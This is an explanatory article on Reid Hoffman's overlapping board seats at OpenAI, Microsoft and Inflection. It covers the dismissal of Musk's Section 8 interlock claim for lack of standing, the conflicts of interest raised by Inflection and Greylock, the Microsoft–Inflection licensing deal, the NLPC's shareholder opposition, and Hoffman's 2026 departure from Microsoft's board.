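On 4 March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction and dismissed the Section 8 claim because Musk and his fellow plaintiffs lacked standing. Standing, the right to bring a claim, requires a present or threatened injury that the court can remedy. When Musk's lawyers asked for the injunction, Hoffman had been off OpenAI's board for about 20 months and Templeton had been gone for more than four.

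The judge distinguished *W. T. Grant* because the director in that case resigned after the government had sued. The government had a live claim when it filed, so the defendants had to show that the conduct would not happen again. Hoffman and Templeton had both left before Musk brought his Section 8 claim, so he had to show that an interlock was likely to resume. The judge relied on *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), in which the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who have no present or threatened injury when they sue cannot presume that a defendant will reoffend.

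Like Musk, the FTC in *TRW* filed its complaint after the director had resigned, which made the case harder to set aside. The judge wrote that she could not follow *TRW* on this point without contradicting later Supreme Court decisions. *TRW* also began as a proceeding inside the FTC, a difference she did not mention, and an agency enforcing the law does not have to show that it was injured. Her ruling therefore doesn't mean that a government case against Hoffman would have failed.

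Musk's lawyers argued that Hoffman might return, and cited articles and interviews suggesting that he was unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board. The judge found this was not enough to show a real threat of a future interlock. She also saw no concrete evidence for their argument that antitrust regulators' suspicions prompted the resignation.

Her reasoning did not address all of Musk's case. The agencies had written that a company's continued possession of sensitive information could allow a claim to continue, and Musk had asked for an order against using such information, but she did not discuss whether this possession was a continuing injury. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* also sought triple damages, which compensate for past harm and don't depend on a risk that the violation will recur. Neither point would clearly have saved the claim against Hoffman. Musk started his own AI company,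 xAI, in March 2023, the month Hoffman left OpenAI's board, so the overlap had little time to harm xAI.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California did not rule on whether the overlap violated Section 8. The judge made no finding on whether Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors, whether an exception applied or whether an observer counts as a director. Hoffman won because Musk had no right to bring the claim.

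### What became of the claims against Hoffman

Hoffman and Templeton still faced a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, partly over the same interlocks. The defendants had argued in February 2025 that the plaintiffs had not shown the injury this law requires, according to *Parties To Musk's Suit Over ChatGPT Funding Seek Dismissal* (Mealey's, 2025). In April, Musk told the court that the interlocks gave him a plausible state claim and that Hoffman and Templeton should remain in the case, according to *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'* (2025), from the legal news service MLex.

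Hoffman and Templeton replied on 16 April that the judge had already rejected the Section 8 claim, according to MLex's *Microsoft defendants advocate in US for dismissal from Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). They acknowledged that she had rejected it for lack of standing. Her ruling therefore did not automatically defeat the state claim, but Musk had a similar problem there, since it is difficult to identify any money or property that he or xAI lost because Hoffman sat on both boards.

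Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) did not resolve whether the interlocks were illegal when she ruled on the first phase of the case on 1 May, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She had split the lawsuit so that the central claims about OpenAI's charitable mission could reach trial quickly, and the state claim over the interlocks was not one of them.

Three weeks later Toberoff and Parkkinen (2025), in the *Second Amended Complaint*, again named Hoffman and Templeton under both laws, though only xAI brought the Section 8 count. It is unclear why that count remained, because the lawyers wrote that they had deleted the claims the judge had dismissed, except for one contract claim they kept for the document's structure. They also wrote that they did not need to repeat dismissed claims to preserve them, and repeating a dismissed count does not revive it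 in any case.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The trial did not cover the antitrust claims, which the judge had left for a possible second phase. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, wrote that the extensive testimony about competition in AI would not make those claims easier to prove. That makes sense for the allegation that Microsoft and OpenAI had a near-monopoly, but evidence that the two competed with each other would help Musk under Section 8.

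Swift reported that by 26 May Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase. The state claim against Hoffman was apparently still undecided then. The Section 8 claim could come back only if the judge reconsidered her March 2025 order or an appeals court reversed it.

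## The conflicts of interest created by Inflection and Greylock

Even if Hoffman could lawfully sit on both boards, his stakes in Inflection and in Greylock's companies gave him conflicts of interest that created three risks. He might favour one organisation he served over another. He might pass confidential information to a rival, perhaps without meaning to. He might profit from a deal between two companies when he had a duty to both.

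### Inflection and OpenAI

Hoffman was still an OpenAI director when he founded Inflection in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. By October this had upset Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote privately to Altman that he felt "betrayed" by Hoffman "founding a direct competitor". Sutskever was also annoyed that Hoffman had told him he couldn't imagine Sutskever objecting. The exchange with Altman became public in January 2026, in the court evidence behind Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

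Altman's reply was more forgiving. He credited Hoffman with past support and help with Microsoft, and called him "generally a good board member" who cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection. But in the messages Heath reproduced, Altman also said he thought Hoffman liked "collecting" status, and that the chance to call himself a co-founder had led him to make "an uncareful decision". Altman added that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back its competitors.

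If Altman was right about where Hoffman's loyalty lay, divided loyalty posed little risk to OpenAI. Hoffman's access to confidential information was a bigger problem. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, testified that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022, more than six months before its release. If Hoffman attended, he learned early how good OpenAI's next model was while Inflection, which he had co-founded, was building its own. That could have shaped his advice to Inflection on how much to spend on computing, even if he never told anyone what he had seen. There is no public evidence that he passed anything on.

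Hoffman stayed on OpenAI's board for about five months after the exchange, and presented his departure in March 2023 as his own decision. His main reason, according to Meyer, was that he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology, though he also mentioned Inflection. Investing in OpenAI's customers would have been a real conflict. If Greylock was considering a startup that paid for access to OpenAI's models, Hoffman might learn at a board meeting that OpenAI was about to cut its prices or launch a product that would ruin the startup. Either would change what Greylock should pay for the startup's shares.

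Semafor gave a different account that November, two days after Altman's dismissal. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave, and that Hoffman was privately unhappy. Altman did not respond to Semafor, and Hoffman declined to comment. Both accounts say there was a conflict of interest, but they differ over who decided that Hoffman should go. The October messages make Semafor's version plausible because they show that Inflection already bothered OpenAI's leaders, but Altman did not call for Hoffman's removal in them.

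According to Semafor, Hoffman's defence was that he had helped create Inflection largely for Suleyman's sake. Semafor added that he did not run the company day to day and that its failure would barely have affected his wealth or reputation, so he had little reason to leak secrets or sabotage OpenAI. This is a good answer to concerns about personal gain, but it is less convincing on the use of information, because a director can use what he knows without intending harm.

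Hoffman also seems not to have met the standard that OpenAI's directors developed for conflicts of interest. Toner testified that between summer 2022 and April 2023 the directors discussed which conflicts were acceptable. They decided to exclude anyone closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. Inflection was such a company, although it is unclear whether they had settled on the rule before Hoffman left.

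Altman did not always apply this standard. In April 2023 he told the board that another director, Adam D'Angelo, should probably step down because of Poe, a chatbot product from his company, Quora. Poe ran on other companies' models, so Toner thought D'Angelo clearly complied with the rule. She suspected that Altman and Greg Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. Hoffman's exit seems different, because Altman valued his help with Microsoft and had no obvious reason other than the conflict to push him out.

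Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have prevented Altman's dismissal, but he would have had to persuade at least one of the four directors who dismissed him. According to GeekWire, these were Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley. If Hoffman had stayed, there would have been seven directors, and four votes would still have been a majority. He could have warned the others how employees and Microsoft would react. Sutskever later testified that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" without Altman, and an experienced director might have made that argument to him before the vote. However, Sutskever was the director Hoffman had offended most.

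Semafor argued that a startup can be better off with a director who appears conflicted than with an inexperienced one. The argument has some merit, but Microsoft badly wanted Altman to keep running OpenAI or, failing that, to join Microsoft. A Microsoft director who argued for keeping Altman would have been most useful to him when the director's own conflict of interest was most serious.

### Greylock's companies and Microsoft

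Hoffman's departure from OpenAI did not reduce his conflicts of interest at Microsoft. When Meyer examined them in December 2023, Inflection's assistant Pi was competing with Microsoft's Copilot. Hoffman had also joined the board of Tome, a Greylock investment, when it first raised money in 2021. Tome's presentation tool competed with PowerPoint.

Tome posed little threat to Microsoft. The greater risk was that information would pass from Microsoft to Tome. A Microsoft director might hear which AI features were coming to PowerPoint and when, which would have been valuable to Tome's managers in deciding what to build.

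Two governance experts told Meyer that directors in this position should choose one company. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," said Charles Elson of the University of Delaware. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors, which advises investors on governance, doubted that recusal from particular votes would be enough, because AI affected every part of a company's operations and strategy.

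David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, countered that companies often invite people with such conflicts onto their boards because they know the industry so well, and that many in California believe knowledge moving between companies creates value. He thought a board had to decide whether that expertise was worth the risk, and whether it trusted the director not to misuse what he learned. Marc Andreessen had similar conflicts at Meta. He sat on its board while his venture firm backed three of its competitors, OpenAI, Mistral and Character AI.

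Berger's argument has some force in Hoffman's case, because Microsoft plainly did not regard Inflection as an enemy. Microsoft had joined Hoffman in investing in the company's $1.3 billion round in June 2023. But the argument holds only if Microsoft's directors weighed the risk, and neither Microsoft nor Hoffman told Meyer whether they did.

### The March 2024 deal with Inflection

The question of personal gain became much more pressing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, made him chief executive of a new division called Microsoft AI, and licensed Inflection's technology. GeekWire reported that the licensing deal was worth $650 million. Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares, so any payout to Inflection's investors had to come from Inflection itself.

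Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and Inflection, but his financial incentives favored Inflection. Reprogrammed and the Greylock entities each owned under 10% of Inflection, so each would have received less than $65 million if Inflection had distributed the whole fee in proportion to ownership. Every extra dollar Microsoft paid could therefore have brought them up to 20 cents combined, although much of Greylock's share would have belonged to its investors. The same dollar would have cost Hoffman almost nothing as a Microsoft shareholder, because he owned a tiny fraction of the company.

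The payouts probably did not follow ownership so closely. According to press reports at the time, Inflection's early backers received about 1.5 times their investment, and those who joined in 2023 received 1.1 times. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would have a good outcome. The amounts that he and Greylock received do not appear to be public. A return of 1.5 times in about two years is respectable but modest for a successful venture investment.

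Hoffman's best defence is that he recused himself from Microsoft's review and approval of the deal, so he did not help approve a price from which he stood to gain through Inflection. But Microsoft's disclosure covers only its own meetings, so it is unclear whether Hoffman also stayed out of Inflection's decision to accept the terms, or whether he spoke to Nadella or Suleyman about the deal before either board met.

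Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology together amounted to a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. The agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion. The British clearance does not settle whether Hoffman was loyal as a director, because a merger review examines a deal's effects on competition and customers.

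### Microsoft's safeguards

Microsoft's board found Hoffman independent in 2024, the year of the Inflection deal. Under the rules of Nasdaq, where Microsoft's shares trade, a director automatically fails to qualify as independent if he is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that receives payments from the company above a set limit. The limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. The licence fee was well over that, but the rule did not apply to Hoffman because he was a director and minority investor at Inflection. The board still had to decide whether his ties would interfere with his judgement, and it concluded that they would not.

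American securities rules also require a company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest, but not that a director is backing a competitor. Microsoft therefore had no duty to tell shareholders in 2023 that Pi competed with Copilot. It did have to disclose Hoffman's interest a year later, when it made a deal with Pi's maker, Inflection.

Hoffman's committee work offered some protection. He sat only on the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, so he did not help police his own conflicts on the Audit Committee or the Governance and Nominating Committee, which assesses directors' independence. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative shareholder group, objected in *Microsoft’s Board Committee Charter Should Get Reid Hoffman Removed from Building* that a venture investor in AI was overseeing Microsoft's policies on responsible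 AI and antitrust. That is a reasonable concern about divided loyalty, though the committee oversees policy and risk rather than approving investments.

The most specific complaint from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) was about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Hoffman wrote on X in October 2025 that Greylock was an investor in Anthropic. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing. The NLPC counted at least six consecutive financial filings in which Microsoft had described Hoffman's interest in Inflection. But the quarterly report covering the Anthropic deal mentioned neither Hoffman nor Anthropic, according to the group's *Does Reid Hoffman Have an Undisclosed Conflict of Interest*.

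The comparison with Inflection is weaker than it looks, because Hoffman had co-founded Inflection and sat on its board, whereas the NLPC pointed only to Greylock's stake in Anthropic. The securities rule on directors' interests generally exempts an interest that consists only of a stake below 10% in the other company. The NLPC did not give the size of Greylock's holding, but a single venture firm is unlikely to hold 10% of a company reportedly valued at $350 billion. At that valuation, $5 billion from Microsoft would buy about 1.4% of Anthropic, so that investment alone can't explain much of any rise in the value of Greylock's shares.

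The NLPC had a better point about recusal. It is not publicly known whether Hoffman took part in any board discussion of the Anthropic deal. Microsoft could have answered that question with a sentence like the one it published about Inflection, even if it had no legal duty to disclose his interest.

### Three years of shareholder opposition

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) urged shareholders to vote against Hoffman in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but for most of that time it ignored his AI conflicts. Its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) reproduces its letters to Microsoft's board from October 2023 and July 2024. In them, the NLPC objected mainly to his political spending and remarks, and to his past association with Jeffrey Epstein. Neither letter mentioned OpenAI, Inflection or Greylock, although the NLPC sent the second four months after the Inflection deal.

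The National Legal and Policy Center raised Hoffman's AI investments in its third campaign against him, in *NLPC Again Opposes Reid Hoffman for Re-Election to Microsoft Board of Directors* (2025). Even then, it put them under the same heading as his public feud with Musk, and its case against him was still mostly political. It did not publish its detailed complaint about Anthropic until March 2026, after the last vote in which Hoffman was a candidate.

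Shareholders re-elected Hoffman every time. In December 2025 he received 99.07% of the vote, with about 5.1 billion shares for him and 48 million against, according to Microsoft (2025). He received a higher percentage than seven of the other eleven candidates, including Nadella, who received 93.46%.

The NLPC's campaign failed, but the result is poor evidence that investors had examined Hoffman's conflicts and found them acceptable. Berger told Meyer that shareholders were not generally focused on such conflicts, and Douglas Chia of Rutgers said that shareholders very rarely vote a director out.

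### Leaving Microsoft's board

When Hoffman gave notice on 2 June 2026 that he would not stand for re-election, he said he wanted to concentrate on Manas AI, a startup he co-founded to discover cancer drugs. "I think I need to get back to founder mode," he told Nadella in a conversation quoted in Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026). According to Reuters (2026), Microsoft said his decision did not result from any disagreement with its executives over policy or operations.

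Microsoft's statement deserves some weight, since securities rules require a company to disclose a disagreement if it knows a director is leaving over it. Hoffman may also have been tired of managing his conflicts. He probably didn't leave for fear of losing the next vote, because he had won 99% of the vote six months earlier.

Hoffman's term ends at the shareholder meeting on 8 December. Hugh Johnston, who chairs the Audit Committee, is leaving at the same time. Microsoft has nominated John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, to join the board, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026).
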